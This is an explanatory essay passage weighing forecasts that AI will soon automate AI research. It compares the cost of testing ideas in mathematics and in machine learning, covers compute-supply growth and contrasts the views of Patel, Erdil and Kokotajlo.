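The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said that equaling experts in every field was most of a decade away. The autumn's results in mathematics were a major reason for the change. AI found proofs through extreme persistence and by combining ideas from different fields, and Patel thinks AI research rewards the same strengths. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, whereas an AI company is happy with a training method that works. Patel also reports the view of Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, that somebody could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If so, the field lacked the hypothesis, since testing it cost so little.

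The comparison with mathematics depends on how much it costs to test an idea. OpenAI tried about 4,000 mathematical problems to get 372 results. If a company tried 4,000 ideas for better training and each test cost as much as that first transformer run, it would spend about $5 million, a trivial sum for it. At $1 million per idea, it would spend $4 billion, most of what OpenAI spent on research and training in 2024. So Patel's argument is much stronger for improvements that show up in small models than for those that only appear at full scale.

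Using AI to do research also costs money. By the end of August, the 10% of OpenAI's researchers who used AI most were each using more than $7,000 worth of coding agents a day, up from about $1,000 at the start of the summer. The agents run on the same kinds of chips as the experiments, so a company short of compute has to choose between generating more hypotheses and testing more of them. Chemists don't face this choice in the same form, because language models don't take up the lab space that chemistry experiments need.

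Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who used to work at Epoch AI, expects slower progress. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, the other guest, puts the first figure above 50%. Erdil argued in 2025 that research effort and compute complement each other, so a large number of AI researchers would soon lack the compute to run enough experiments. Whitfill and Wu's second estimate supports this, but their first contradicts it. METR's findings have moved the debate towards Kokotajlo and Patel, but the supply of compute was growing fast in the period they cover, so they don't test Erdil's argument directly.

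### How fast the supply of compute is growing

In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Epoch AI (October 2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, says that about a third of the computing power coming online this year is for OpenAI and Anthropic.

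Even if experiments are the only limit on AI research, that limit is loosening quickly. With the supply of computing power growing 2.5-fold a year, a company that keeps its share could run about 100 times as many tests of a given size after five years. In Greenblatt's formula, this growth alone would make research about 50% faster each year, before allowing for improvements getting harder to find. But if the computing power needed to train the largest models also grows 2.5-fold a year, the number of full-scale tests won't rise.

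Few other sciences can expand their instruments this quickly. Factories make chips by the million, almost any experiment can use any chip, and a company can move thousands of them from one project to another in a day. CERN's member states won't decide on the next collider until about 2028. Drug companies can't increase the number of patients with a rare disease, and a study of ageing in mice takes two years however many mice the laboratory owns. DNA sequencing comes closest, because its machines are also mass-produced, but it covers only part of what a biologist has to measure. The doubling at Anthropic therefore overstates what AI could do for a laboratory that can't add experiments, unless AI also raises the share of its experiments that succeed.
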